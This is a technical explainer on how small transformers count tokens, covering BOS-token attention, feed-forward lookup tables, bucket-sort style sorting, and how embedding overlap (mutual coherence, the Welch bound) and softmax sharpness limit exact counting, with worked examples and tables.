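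The cosine similarities between the network's embeddings (dot products after scaling each vector to length one) cluster around three values: one for equal tokens, one for different tokens and one for a token and the BOS token. After the softmax, the weight on the BOS token depends on how many times a token occurs. Unlike the construction, the network has comparatively low attention between equal tokens and high attention between different ones. When a token has more copies, the non-BOS tokens therefore draw less attention in total, so the BOS token's share must rise with the count, whereas in the construction it falls. The output layer can use either pattern, because it only needs the share to change consistently with the count.

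To test whether the feed-forward layer really uses this share, Behrens and colleagues bypassed the attention layer and fed in artificial mixed tokens of the form

α·e_$ + (1 − α)·e_D + e_B

The final term represents the residual connection at a B. The researchers varied α, the BOS token's share, and recorded which count the layer predicted. They then compared the results with the shares that attention actually assigns, in one sequence, to letters occurring one, three and five times. The predicted count depends on α and stayed essentially the same when they repeated the test with different combinations of B, C, D and E.

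This is better evidence than a resemblance between learned weights and a construction, because the experiment changes one quantity and measures the effect on the output. The layer's input is also unnatural, since a real mixed token at a B that occurs five times would contain a good deal of e_B and several other letters. The prediction still follows α, which suggests that the layer's output does not depend on how the rest of the attention is divided. However, the test covers only one network, which Behrens and colleagues picked for its accuracy.

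### Tagging the query

Query count needs an answer only at the last position, so a version of the trick works without an additional token. Yehudai and colleagues call this version CountAttend. The last position always holds a copy of the token being counted, so it can serve as the marker. A positional embedding tags it with a coordinate that is 1 at that position and 0 everywhere else.

The last position then attends to the sequence with score κ for copies of its own token and, if the embeddings are orthogonal, 0 for all other tokens. If κ is large, each of the k copies gets a weight of about 1/k, including the one that carries the tag. The residual connection adds a constant 1 in the same coordinate as the tag, which a bias can remove. In the running example, the last token is a B and the tag has weight 1/3. A BOS token would have had weight 1/4, because it would share the attention with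 the three copies of B.

For the histogram task, each position would need its own tag, and the feed-forward layer would have to read a different tag at each position. A single BOS token works for all positions.

The reciprocal of the tag's weight is k plus an error from the mismatches. With orthogonal embeddings, each mismatch adds e^(−κ), so the total error is at most (L − k)e^(−κ). This error stays below one half if the softmax's sharpness, κ, is at least ln(2L), which is about 3.0 for L = 10 and 7.6 for L = 1,000. Embeddings that overlap need a larger κ because mismatches then score above zero.

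### How wide a layer the reciprocal needs

In Yehudai and colleagues' setting, the network outputs a number rather than a class, so the feed-forward layer has to turn x = 1/k into k. Their construction uses four ReLU neurons for each possible count. The combined output of these four neurons is k when x lies between 1/(k + ½) and 1/(k − ½), and 0 elsewhere, apart from a very narrow ramp on each side. Summing these outputs over all possible counts takes 4L neurons, or 4,000 for L = 1,000.

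To output exactly k at every x = 1/k, a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons needs a width that grows in proportion to L. Such a network computes a piecewise linear function with at most one corner per neuron. The curve 1/x bends everywhere, so a straight line can pass through at most two of the points (1, 1), (1/2, 2), (1/3, 3) and so on. The function therefore needs at least L/2 pieces, which takes at least L/2 − 1 neurons.

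Yehudai and colleagues state the same growth for a weaker requirement, that the output be within one half of k. Their proof argues that the function must have a corner somewhere between 1/k and 1/(k − 3) for every k. The inequality behind this step fails for every k from 4 upwards, which covers all the cases where it is needed. The line 4.5 − 4x is a counterexample:

| x | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
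| True count | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 4.5 − 4x | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.17 | 3.5 |

One straight piece is enough for all four counts. The line 12.5 − 36x does the same for counts from 4 to 9, and it meets the first line at x = 1/4. Continuing with one piece from each perfect square to the next, nine pieces cover every count up to 100, while exact output would need at least 50. A few of these values are off by exactly one half, so a network that rounds its output would need slightly shorter pieces. A straight line can't stay within one half of the curve over a much longer range of counts, so the required width at this tolerance grows like √L rather than L.

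The correction makes the layer narrower, but the inversion is still difficult because the pieces are steep. The piece from 81 to 100 has a slope of −8,100. 1/99 and 1/100 differ by only about 0.0001, so a small error in the attention weight becomes a large error in the count.

The *bos+sftm* construction uses one hidden neuron at any length L. This is consistent with the √L bound because the neuron doesn't have to output the count k. It outputs a number that decreases as k grows, and the output layer, which has L classes, maps that number back to k.

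With sharp matching, and a BOS token that has its own coordinate, the neuron's value is γ = 1/(k + 1). Let the score of class c be

2(c + 1) − (c + 1)²γ

This is a straight line in γ, so W₂ and b₂ can implement it directly. Completing the square turns it into 1/γ − γ(c + 1 − 1/γ)². The first term is the same for every class, so the class with the highest score is the one whose c + 1 is closest to 1/γ. For L = 3:

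| γ | Class 1: 4 − 4γ | Class 2: 6 − 9γ | Class 3: 8 − 16γ | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 | class 1 |
| 1/3 | 2.67 | 3 | 2.67 | class 2 |
| 1/4 | 3 | 3.75 | 4 | class 3 |

Geometrically, each class contributes a line that touches the curve 1/γ at its count, and the argmax picks the highest line at the given γ. The same readout works at κ = 1 if c + 1 in the formula is replaced by c + 1 + (L − c)/e, the reciprocal of the BOS weight at count c.

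The output layer therefore holds the parameters needed for inversion, two for each of the L classes. This works only if the count is the network's final answer. In Lindner and colleagues' sorting program, a second attention layer uses the count as a position, so the hidden neurons between the two attention layers have to do the inversion.

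## Counting with a lookup table in the feed-forward layer

A network with a fixed mixing matrix can count if its feed-forward layer has one neuron for each of the T vocabulary items, even though it can't compare tokens while it mixes them.

Behrens and colleagues prove this for *lin* with orthogonal embeddings of length one, which require d ≥ T. Every entry of the mixing matrix is 1/L. At a position that holds token s, the mixed token is then

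x̄'_ℓ = (the sum over all t of (n_t/L)·e_t) + e_s

where n_t is the number of times token t occurs. The sum is the histogram of the whole sequence divided by L, so only e_s, from the residual connection, differs between positions.

The columns of W₁ are the T embeddings, so p = T, and every entry of the bias b₁ is −1. Because the embeddings are orthogonal, the input to neuron t is the coefficient of e_t minus 1. For the token s at the current position, this is n_s/L + 1 − 1 = k/L. For any other token, it is n_t/L − 1, which is negative because another token can fill at most L − 1 positions. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so only neuron s stays active, with value k/L.

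At a B in the running example [A, B, D, D, B, B], neuron B holds 3/6 + 1 − 1 = 0.5, and multiplying by L = 6 gives the count of 3. The values before ReLU are:

| Token at the position | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | Neuron D | Active value × 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.167 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.667 | 1 |
| D | −0.833 | −0.5 | −1 | 0.333 | 2 |
| B | −0.833 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.667 | 3 |

Only one neuron is active at a time, and the output doesn't need to depend on which one, so all T rows of W₂ can be the same. Each row can hold L times the slopes that relation-based counting uses to turn one number into a class.

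Averaging makes relation-based counting harder, but it helps here. It keeps every entry of the histogram at or below 1, so the extra 1 from the residual connection is enough to lift the current token's neuron above all the others. If the mixing weights were 1 instead of 1/L, then at the A, neuron A would hold 2 before the bias and neuron B would hold 3. Any bias low enough to silence neuron B would also silence neuron A.

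The same construction works for *lin+sftm*, because softmax turns every entry of a matrix into 1/L when all the entries are equal.

### When attention also compares the tokens

*Dot+sftm* can use the same feed-forward layer. With orthogonal embeddings and κ = 1, a position whose token occurs k times gives each copy a weight of e/(ek + L − k) and every other position a weight of 1/(ek + L − k). The k copies together contribute k times the first weight, and the residual connection and the bias cancel as before. The active neuron therefore holds

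ek/(ek + L − k)

Every other neuron holds n_t/(ek + L − k) − 1. This is negative because n_t is at most L − k, so these neurons again output zero.

For L = 6, the active neuron holds 0.352, 0.576 and 0.731 at counts of 1, 2 and 3, which are no longer proportional to the count. Behrens and colleagues give the formula k = Lγ/(e − (e − 1)γ) for recovering the count k from the neuron's value γ. The output layer can't carry out this division, but, as with the BOS token's weight, it can still identify the count if the lines of neighbouring classes cross between neighbouring values. The first two crossings could be at 0.46 and 0.65, for example.

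The comparison in attention contributes little to this mechanism, and too much of it does harm. For a general sharpness κ, the active neuron holds e^κ·k/(e^κ·k + L − k). With L = 6 this gives:

| Count k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| κ = 0 | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.833 | 1 |
| κ = 1 | 0.352 | 0.576 | 0.731 | 0.845 | 0.931 | 1 |
| κ = 3 | 0.801 | 0.909 | 0.953 | 0.976 | 0.990 | 1 |

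At κ = 0 the attention is uniform and the network is the same as *lin*. As κ grows, the copies of the token receive nearly all the weight however many there are, so the values for different counts end up close together just below 1. Sharper matching therefore gradually removes the information about the counts, whereas with a BOS token it makes them easier to recover.

The attention in *dot+sftm* can distinguish equal tokens from different ones, but a single neuron can't use the result. The count appears along e_B at a B and along e_A at the A, and softmax leaves no information about it in any direction shared by all the embeddings. The feed-forward layer therefore has to measure each token's direction separately and use a bias of −1 to discard the measurements for the T − 1 tokens not at the current position.

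This explains why T neurons are enough and why one is not. Some numbers below T are also enough when the vocabulary is very large, which Behrens and colleagues don't rule out. For example, if the embeddings' entries are all +1 or −1 and the tokens are mixed uniformly, each coordinate of the average lies between −1 and 1, so adding it to the entry from the residual connection can't reverse that entry's sign. The absolute values of the mixed token's coordinates therefore add up to d(1 + k/L), plus an error from the overlaps between different tokens. Two ReLU neurons can compute one absolute value, so 2d neurons are enough if the overlaps are small.

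Yehudai and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality to bound the overlaps of random sign vectors. By that bound, about 18,000 coordinates are enough for a vocabulary of a million tokens at L = 10. The feed-forward layer would need about 36,000 neurons, far fewer than a million. At T = 32 this method saves nothing, so it doesn't conflict with the finding that trained *dot+sftm* networks approach 100% accuracy only when p exceeds T.

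### The Histogram solution to query count

Yehudai and colleagues independently arrived at the same idea for query count, which they call the "Histogram" solution. Each token's embedding is a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. One attention head has a query matrix of zero, which makes all its scores equal, so its output u₁ is the histogram divided by L. A second head attends sharply to copies of the last token. Averaging identical vectors leaves them unchanged, so its output u₂ is the last token's embedding.

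The feed-forward layer has d neurons, and neuron i computes

ReLU(L·u₁[i] − G·(1 − u₂[i]))

where G is a large constant. On the running example, whose last token is a B, neuron B holds 6 × 0.5 = 3 and pays no penalty. Neuron D would hold 2, but the penalty of G pushes it below zero, and the same happens to neuron A. The constant G has the job that the bias of −1 has in the *lin* construction.

Yehudai and colleagues also describe a one-head version in which the residual connection replaces the second head. It stores the histogram in one half of the coordinates and the last token in the other half, which is why their theorem requires d > 2T. The construction by Behrens and colleagues shows that the two vectors can instead share the same T coordinates, because the entries of the average never exceed 1 and the token's own 1 is added to its entry.

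Yehudai and colleagues note that if the embeddings are orthogonal but not one-hot, the network must rotate them into one-hot form before it can extract the count. W₁ has the embeddings as its columns, so it already performs this rotation, and no separate step is needed here either.

The Histogram solution works for only one input length, because its weights include the factor L. For variable lengths, Yehudai and colleagues suggest adding positional embeddings and a feed-forward layer that computes 1/x. This reintroduces the inversion problem, which a lookup table avoids when the length is fixed.

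Their second task, *most frequent element*, also starts from the histogram. No token in the residual connection identifies the right entry in this task, so the feed-forward layer has to find the maximum of all T entries. Yehudai and colleagues cite a construction with one hidden layer of width proportional to T². A deeper network that compares entries in pairs, like a knockout tournament, needs only width proportional to T and depth proportional to log T.

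### Lookup tables in trained networks

Behrens and colleagues looked for this mechanism in two trained networks with T = 32 and L = 10. The first, a *dot+sftm* network with p = d = 32, gets 99.47% of counts right. The second, a *lin+sftm* network with p = d = 64, gets all of them right.

The mixing weights of the *lin+sftm* network are about 0.09 off the diagonal and 0.16 on it, close to the construction's 0.1 everywhere. The difference is harmless because the extra 0.07 on each position's own token acts like a 7% stronger residual connection, which adds the same amount at every count. In the *dot+sftm* network, the weights depend on the sequence and are higher between equal tokens than between different ones, so training produced a comparison that the lookup table doesn't require.

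Attention patterns alone can't show what the feed-forward layer does with its input, so Behrens and colleagues tested that layer separately. They fed it artificial mixed tokens of the form

α_B·e_B + α_C·e_C + α_D·e_D + R

where the three coefficients add up to one and R, which stands for the residual connection, is e_B, e_C or e_D. A lookup table makes a clear prediction. With R = e_B, the count should depend on α_B, and it shouldn't matter how C and D divide the rest. When R changes to e_C, the same mixture should get a count that depends on α_C. A layer that measured one direction common to all tokens would have no reason to switch from one coefficient to another.

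In both networks, the predicted count depended strongly on the coefficient of the token in R and only weakly on the others. The class boundaries in *dot+sftm* were unevenly spaced, which is consistent with the formula above. With κ = 1 and L = 10, the coefficient required by the construction rises from 0.23 to 0.40 between counts of 1 and 2, but only from 0.92 to 0.96 between counts of 8 and 9.

These inputs are more natural than those in the corresponding test of the BOS token, since a real sequence of Bs, Cs and Ds produces mixtures of this form. But the test covers only three of the 32 tokens and does not examine the inside of the feed-forward layer. It shows that the layer distinguishes the tokens' directions, but not that each token has its own neuron.

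Some trained networks apparently spread a token's count across several neurons. Behrens and colleagues tested the best *lin+sftm* network for each combination of d and p on sequences containing only two different tokens, one of which occurred between one and nine times. If a single neuron carried the count, the score of each output class would change linearly with the count, as in the construction. In some of the networks, including some with 100% accuracy, the scores follow a curve instead.

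The singular values of W₁, which measure how strongly the layer responds along each independent input direction, fit this looser picture. Behrens and colleagues computed them for networks with at least 99% accuracy and with both d and p at or above T. In the variants that can only use inventory-based counting, the 32 largest singular values stand out from the rest when p is larger than 32. These layers respond mainly to 32 directions, the same as the number of tokens, even where the neurons don't match the tokens one to one.

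### Sorting by counting

A histogram is also enough to sort a sequence. In the running example, the totals up to and including each letter are 1 for A, 4 for B, 4 for C and 6 for D. The fifth letter of the sorted sequence is the first one whose running total reaches 5, which is D. This method is called bucket sort, and it works whenever the alphabet is small enough to keep one total per symbol. To find the fifth letter, the network needs the histogram and the position number. The token at the fifth position of the input matters only because it is counted in the histogram. Positional information therefore has the role in sorting that the residual token has in counting.

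Weiss and colleagues proposed this explanation for their one-layer sorting networks, whose attention was relatively uniform. With an alphabet of 100 symbols, these networks averaged 99.0% accuracy, compared with 99.8% for networks with the two layers that the RASP program needs. Networks with one layer, two heads and a doubled embedding dimension averaged 99.9%.

The smaller of these one-layer networks had 256 embedding dimensions and 512 hidden neurons, enough for 100 orthogonal embeddings and several neurons per symbol. If attention were exactly uniform, the only token information each position received from the rest of the sequence would be the histogram, so a network that sorted correctly would have to use the token counts. But "relatively uniform" attention is a weaker condition, and Weiss and colleagues did not test the feed-forward layer as Behrens and colleagues did.

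Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, trained two-layer transformers to sort lists of sixteen distinct integers. In some of the networks, removing the second attention layer made no difference, so these networks sort with one attention layer, like those of Weiss and colleagues. But the attention in these newer networks is far from uniform. Each number's attention goes mostly to the next larger number in the list, with smaller weights on other larger numbers.

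Huang, Bakalova and colleagues found a similar pattern in a sorting model that they converted into a short program (*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, 2026). *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes attention heads that sometimes divide the vocabulary into regions.

The difference in tasks probably explains much of this. The networks of Gatmiry and colleagues write out the sorted list one number at a time, so at each step they only need to find the smallest number above the last one written. Their integers never repeat, so the networks don't need to count them. The networks of Weiss and colleagues have to fill all positions at once, and their input sequences contain many repeated tokens.

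Huang and colleagues did find a histogram in another task, naming the most frequent character in a string. Their method reduced a one-layer model and a four-layer model to equivalent three-line programs. Attention collects the histogram, whose entries directly become the output scores, so the most frequent character gets the highest score. This task needs no lookup table because the model has to output the character, not its count.

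### What the table costs

Behrens and colleagues describe inventory-based counting as the more expensive strategy, since the feed-forward layer has to store the whole vocabulary. This is correct for two networks with the same kind of attention, which differ only in feed-forward width. But relation-based counting requires attention, whose 2d² parameters can far outnumber the L² of a fixed mixing matrix. Adding up all the parameters, with d = T throughout, gives a less one-sided picture:

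| Network | T = 32, L = 10 | T = 32, L = 100 | T = 1,000, L = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *dot*, relation-based, p = 1 | 3,125 | 3,305 | 3,001,021 |
| *lin*, inventory-based, p = T | 2,510 | 15,380 | 2,011,110 |
| *dot+sftm*, inventory-based, p = T | 4,458 | 7,428 | 4,011,010 |

For short sequences, *lin* with a lookup table has the fewest parameters of any network in the table. It has fewer than relation-based *dot* as long as T is more than about 1.6 times L. For long sequences, relation-based counting needs far fewer parameters, because the mixing matrix of *lin* grows with L² and each hidden neuron in the lookup table needs an output weight for every possible count.

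The two constructions also differ in what the network has to learn, which parameter totals don't show. In the relation-based construction, W_Q and W_K are multiples of the identity matrix, so only the embeddings contain information about specific tokens. With a lookup table, the network has to store the vocabulary in both the embedding table and W₁, and the two copies have to match. Adding a new token to a relation-based network requires only a new embedding with the right overlaps, while a network with a lookup table also needs a new neuron.

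At L = 10, most of the parameters in all three networks are in matrices whose size depends on d. Halving d to 16 at T = 32 would shrink relation-based *dot* from 3,125 parameters to 1,061, a larger reduction than any change of counting method in the table.

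## More tokens than embedding dimensions

Token embeddings can all be orthogonal only if the embedding dimension d is at least the number of distinct tokens T. With fewer dimensions, some embeddings must overlap, and each token then affects the counts of the tokens it overlaps with.

The running example [A, B, D, D, B, B] shows the damage at T = 4 and d = 2. The best that four unit vectors can do in a plane is to point at 0°, 45°, 90° and 135°. If these are the embeddings of A, B, C and D, then A is orthogonal to C and B is orthogonal to D, but every other pair has an overlap of 0.71 or −0.71. The embeddings of the sequence add up to e_A + 3e_B + 2e_D. The dot product of this sum with a token's embedding, its "reading", should be the token's count:

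| Token | True count | Leaks from other tokens | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +2.12 from B, −1.41 from D | 1.71 |
| D | 2 | −0.71 from A | 1.29 |
| B | 3 | +0.71 from A | 3.71 |

A occurs only once, but its reading is higher than that of D, which occurs twice.

A third dimension solves the problem. Four unit vectors can point to the corners of a tetrahedron, where every pair has an overlap of −1/3. A token that occurs k times then has a reading of k − (6 − k)/3, which is −0.67, 0.67 and 2 for counts of 1, 2 and 3. These readings are all wrong, but the error depends only on the count, so a network with a fixed sequence length can correct it. For any T, T vectors can be arranged the same way in T − 1 dimensions, forming a regular simplex. Overlap is therefore a problem only when it is uneven, because the error then depends on which other tokens are in the sequence.

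### Mutual coherence and the Welch bound

The usual measure of overlap is the *mutual coherence* M, which comes from signal processing. For a set of unit vectors, M is the largest absolute overlap between any two of them. It is 0 for orthogonal vectors, 1/3 for the tetrahedron and 0.71 for the four vectors in the plane.

The *Welch bound* gives a minimum for M:

M ≥ √((T − d)/(d(T − 1)))

Fickus and Mixon (2015), in *Tables of the existence of equiangular tight frames*, give a short proof. Write the overlaps of all pairs into a T × T table, with ones on the diagonal. The eigenvalues of this table add up to T, none of them is negative, and at most d of them are nonzero. Their squares add up to the same total as the squares of the table's entries. That total is smallest when the d eigenvalues are all equal to T/d, which makes it T²/d. The diagonal contributes T to the total and each of the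 other T(T − 1) entries contributes at most M², so

T + T(T − 1)M² ≥ T²/d

and solving for M gives the bound.

For T = 32, the bound is 0.03 at d = 31, 0.18 at d = 16, 0.31 at d = 8 and 0.48 at d = 4. For very large vocabularies it approaches 1/√d.

Language models normally have far more tokens than dimensions. Luisto (2025) reports in *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* that BERT-family models have vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 tokens, and that the base version has 768 dimensions. The Welch bound for 30,000 vectors in 768 dimensions is only 0.036, but when Luisto scaled BERT base's embeddings to length one, their average overlap was 0.14 in the version that distinguishes capital letters and 0.44 in the one that doesn't. Luisto points out that such models have no reason to make all overlaps small, since they also use the embeddings to represent similarities between tokens.

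### The worst case for a summed histogram

Yehudai and colleagues use the Welch bound to show how badly a plain sum of embeddings can fail. If T is at least 2d, the bound gives M ≥ 1/√(2d − 1). Take the two tokens with the largest overlap and fill half of the sequence with each. The last token then occurs L/2 times, but its reading is

L/2 + (L/2)M

because every copy of the other token adds M. (If the overlap is negative, the reading is too low by the same amount.) The error is therefore at least L/(2√(2d − 1)). At T = 32 and d = 16, this is 0.9 for a sequence of 10 tokens and 9 for a sequence of 100.

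In their theorem, the error grows like √L because the last step of the proof sets d equal to L. In a network with fixed d, the error grows in proportion to L.

The tetrahedron shows that an error in the reading doesn't have to cause a wrong answer. But correcting for a constant overlap doesn't help much when d is far below T. Subtracting the same number from every entry of the overlap table raises its rank by at most one, so the correction helps at most as much as one extra dimension would.

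### How much noise a count can tolerate

Exact counting is still possible with some overlap, because counts are whole numbers. A reading of 2.3 can stand for a count of 2 if no sequence with a different count can produce it. The gap between the values for neighbouring counts is called the margin, and counting stays exact despite noise as long as the ranges of readings for different counts stay separate. Proposition 4.4 of *Understanding Counting in Small Transformers*, by Behrens and colleagues, gives the amount of coherence each type of network can tolerate.

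In *lin* with a lookup table, the neuron for the current token holds its reading divided by L. The k copies of the token contribute k to the reading, and each of the other L − k tokens contributes something between −M and M. The reading therefore lies between k − (L − k)M and k + (L − k)M. The highest reading for a count of k must be below the lowest reading for k + 1:

k + (L − k)M < k + 1 − (L − k − 1)M

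This simplifies to M < 1/(2(L − k) − 1). The condition is strictest at k = 1, where the most other tokens are present, and there it becomes

M < 1/(2L − 3)

For L = 10, the limit is 1/17 ≈ 0.0588. At M = 0.05, a count of 1 gives readings from 0.55 to 1.45 and a count of 2 gives readings from 1.6 to 2.4, so the ranges don't overlap. At M = 0.06, the ranges are 0.46 to 1.54 and 1.52 to 2.48, so a reading of 1.53 could come from either count.

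The neurons for all other tokens must also stay at zero. This requires M to be below 1/(L + 1), which is no stricter once L is at least 4.

If the coherence M has to stay below μ, the Welch bound requires d to be greater than T/(1 + (T − 1)μ²). With T = 32 and μ = 1/17, this is 28.9, so *lin* needs at least 29 dimensions by this criterion, only three fewer than with orthogonal embeddings.

Relation-based counting in *dot* with one neuron has the same limit on M. The construction adds a coordinate with the same value, α, to each of T unit vectors in d − 1 dimensions, which raises the minimum d to 30. The hidden neuron measures only this coordinate, so it receives the sum of the attention scores, which is again k plus one overlap for each mismatch. Behrens and colleagues keep α close to zero so that it doesn't reduce the margin. This isn't necessary, because the coordinate adds α² to every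 score, whether or not the tokens match. The total, Lα², is the same for every count, so a bias can remove it.

### Squared overlaps

*Dot* tolerates much more overlap if it also has a lookup table, with p = T. Its attention scores are the overlaps divided by L, so another token with overlap o enters the mixed token with weight o/L. The neuron for the current token then takes its dot product with the mixed token, which multiplies that weight by o again. Each such token contributes o² to the reading, so an overlap of 0.3 adds only 0.09.

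Squaring has a second advantage, which is that the noise can't be negative. The reading lies between k and k + (L − k)M², so the noise can use the whole gap between two counts, whereas noise in both directions can use only about half of it. The condition is (L − k)M² < 1, and at k = 1 it becomes

M < 1/√(L − 1)

For L = 10 the limit is 1/3, and the formula for d gives 7.2, so the network needs at least 8 dimensions. *Understanding Counting in Small Transformers* gives the minimum as 7, but the Welch bound at d = 7 is 0.339, slightly above the limit.

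For example, the tables by Fickus and Mixon list a set of 36 unit vectors in 15 dimensions whose overlaps are all 0.2 or −0.2. With these as embeddings, the condition for *lin* guarantees exact counts for sequences of up to 3 tokens, and the condition for *dot* with a lookup table guarantees them for up to 25.

Random embeddings show the same contrast for large vocabularies. With a million tokens and L = 10, the bound that Yehudai and colleagues use for random sign vectors guarantees suitable embeddings at about 500 dimensions for *dot* with a lookup table and about 16,000 for *lin*. Both are far below a million, although the lookup table still needs a million neurons. Random vectors don't help at T = 32, where the same bound requires about 125 dimensions even for *dot*, more than the number of tokens.

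The minimum d from the Welch bound also depends strongly on the length of the sequence. For T = 32 it is:

| L | *lin*, p = T | *dot*, p = 1 | *dot*, p = T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 21 | 4 |
| 10 | 29 | 30 | 8 |
| 15 | 31 | 32 | 10 |
| 30 | 32 | 32 | 16 |

At L = 30 the formula for *dot* with one neuron gives 33, but orthogonal embeddings make more than 32 unnecessary.

Behrens and colleagues also trained networks at L = 5, 15 and 30. At L = 5, *lin* visibly benefited from the tolerance for noise, as the table suggests. At L = 30, accuracy was far below what the constructions allow, even for networks without softmax. They hypothesize that training gets much harder as the number of possible inputs grows.

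Squared overlaps also predict that *dot* will overcount when d is too small, because every mismatch that isn't orthogonal raises the reading. In the plane example at the start of this section, squaring the overlaps gives readings of 3.5 for A, 2.5 for D and 3.5 for B, where the true counts are 1, 2 and 3.

*Understanding Counting in Small Transformers* compares predicted with true counts for trained *dot* networks with T = 32, L = 10 and p = 32. The networks overcount more as d shrinks. This fits the squared noise, but it doesn't prove that they use the lookup table. A trained output layer can also shift its class boundaries to compensate for the average noise, so only the variation around that average makes errors unavoidable.

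### Which embeddings exist

The minimum values of d in the table assume that some set of embeddings attains the Welch bound, and usually none does. As *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) explains, only an equiangular tight frame attains it. In such a frame, all pairs of vectors have the same absolute overlap and the vectors cover all directions evenly.

Sets of vectors that attain the bound, called equiangular tight frames, are rare. With real numbers, a frame of T vectors in d dimensions needs T ≤ d(d + 1)/2, except in the trivial case d = 1. For T = 32, this rules out d = 2 to 7, and several further conditions in Fickus and Mixon's survey rule out d = 8 to 30. The regular simplex attains the bound at d = 31.

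Behrens and colleagues therefore tried to construct embeddings by hand. For *dot* with a lookup table, they succeeded at d = 12. Their embeddings have a coherence of 0.299, which is below the limit of 1/3, so the network counts perfectly at L = 10. The Welch bound would allow a coherence as low as 0.232 at this d. It does not determine whether suitable embeddings exist for d between 8 and 11.

They found no embeddings that attain the Welch bound for *lin* at d = 29 or for *dot* with one neuron at d = 30. No embeddings in 29 dimensions satisfy even the weaker condition M < 1/17 ≈ 0.0588. When d is only slightly smaller than T, a bound that Bukh and Cox proved in *Nearly orthogonal vectors and small antipodal spherical codes* (2018) is stricter than Welch's. *A Delsarte-Style Proof of the Bukh-Cox Bound* (Magsino, Mixon and Parshall, 2019) gives a formula for it, by which 32 vectors in 29 dimensions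 have a coherence of at least 9/151 ≈ 0.0596. The one-neuron construction at d = 30 fails for the same reason, because its separate counting coordinate leaves only 29 dimensions for the unit vectors.

But different constructions work at both sizes. One construction splits 30 of the 32 tokens into three groups of ten, with an overlap of −1/19 between tokens in the same group and 1/19 between tokens in different groups. The sum of the embeddings is then the same vector for all three groups, which removes two dimensions, so the 30 embeddings fit into 28. The remaining two tokens get one dimension each, for a total of 30 dimensions with M = 1/19 ≈ 0.0526.

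A weighted sum of these embeddings has the same dot product with all 32 of them. This sum can serve as the counting direction, so *dot* with one neuron works at d = 30 without a separate coordinate.

*Lin* doesn't need a counting direction and can save one more dimension. Subtracting 1/21 from every entry of the overlap table, including the diagonal, gives a table that vectors in 29 dimensions can produce. This lowers every reading by L/21, which a change in the bias can correct. Dimensions of 29 and 30 are therefore sufficient, but the result for *lin* assumes that a constant overlap is harmless, and a limit on M alone doesn't include that assumption.

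### Suppressing overlaps with a sharp softmax

Softmax can make the leaks as small as necessary, even when the embeddings overlap heavily, because it turns differences between scores into ratios between weights. If a match has a score of 1 and a mismatch has a score of J, the mismatch gets e^(−κ(1−J)) times the weight of the match. At J = 0.9 and κ = 30, that is about 5%. In relation-based counting without softmax, the same mismatch would count for 90% of a match.

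The network still needs a way to recover the count after softmax, such as a BOS token. Suppose that the BOS token has the same score as a match, and let J be the largest overlap between two different tokens. (Negative overlaps are harmless here, so J is the largest signed overlap and not the largest absolute one.) The reciprocal of the BOS token's weight is then 1 + k plus noise, and the noise is at most

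(L − k)e^(−κ(1−J))

Yehudai and colleagues show for CountAttend, where the noise has the same form, that it stays below one half if

κ ≥ ln(2L)/(1 − J)

Networks that output classes can use a slightly smaller κ. The noise can only be positive, so these networks can tolerate noise almost as large as the gap between two counts, and κ ≥ ln(L − 1)/(1 − J) is enough. At L = 10, this lowers the numerator from 3.0 to 2.2.

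The only limit these conditions put on J is that it must be less than 1. Without softmax, longer sequences require embeddings with smaller overlaps and therefore more dimensions. Softmax lets the same embeddings work for any length L if κ is large enough, and the required κ grows only with the logarithm of L.

Proposition 4.5 in *Understanding Counting in Small Transformers* uses this to build *bos+sftm* networks with few dimensions and one hidden neuron. Each token's embedding is its number in binary, scaled to length one. Token 5, for instance, starts out as 000101. The codes for 1 to T take ⌈log₂(T + 1)⌉ coordinates, where the brackets mean rounding up. Two more coordinates serve the BOS token. One gives it a score of 1 with every other token, and the other is zero for all tokens except the BOS token, so the hidden neuron can measure the BOS token's weight there. The total is

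d = ⌈log₂(T + 1)⌉ + 2

For T = 32 this gives 8, but the paper reports 7. The paper's value of 6 for T = 31 is also one too low.

The extra 1 inside the logarithm is needed because a code of all zeros can't be scaled to length one. Using +1 and −1 as digits avoids this problem. Five such digits provide exactly 32 codes, so d = 7 is possible after all. The largest overlap after scaling also falls, from 0.894 between 11110 and 11111 in ordinary binary to 0.6 between two sign codes that differ in one digit.

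The proposition includes the same claim for *dot+sftm* with p = T, but the proof for this case is only a remark that the choice of κ is analogous. The analogy fails because there is no BOS token. Without one, sharp matching pushes the values for different counts close together, and the small differences that remain depend mostly on which other tokens are present.

For the binary codes at L = 10, Yehudai and colleagues' formula gives κ = 28.4. With this κ, the neuron for token 31 holds 0.995 if token 31 occurs five times and token 30 fills the other positions. If token 31 occurs only once, the neuron holds 1.000 when token 32, which is orthogonal to it, fills the other nine positions, and 0.967 when token 30 fills them. A count of 1 can therefore produce values both above and below one produced by a count of 5, so this κ doesn't solve the task. Some other set of weights might still solve it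 at this size.

### Four dimensions, and the price in precision

With a BOS token, even d = 4 is enough for any vocabulary. Behrens and colleagues place the token embeddings on a quarter of a circle, giving token t the two coordinates

(√(t/T), √((T − t)/T))

and add the same two coordinates for the BOS token. All these vectors have length one and no two are the same, so J is less than 1. They coded such a network by hand for T = 32 and L = 10.

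The construction requires a very large κ. Neighbouring tokens in the middle of the arc are separated by an angle of about 1/T, and the cosine of a small angle differs from 1 by half its square, so 1 − J is about 1/(2T²). (The paper gives the scaling of this gap as 1/T.) Spacing the tokens evenly around the full circle would make the smallest angle 2π/T and reduce the necessary κ by a factor of about 40, without adding a dimension.

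The choice of embeddings therefore trades dimensions against sharpness. For T = 32 and L = 10, Yehudai and colleagues' formula gives:

| Token embeddings | d, with two coordinates for BOS | Largest overlap J | Required κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codes of +1 and −1 | 7 | 0.600 | 7.5 |
| Binary codes of 0 and 1 | 8 | 0.894 | 28.4 |
| Even spacing on a full circle | 4 | 0.981 | 156 |
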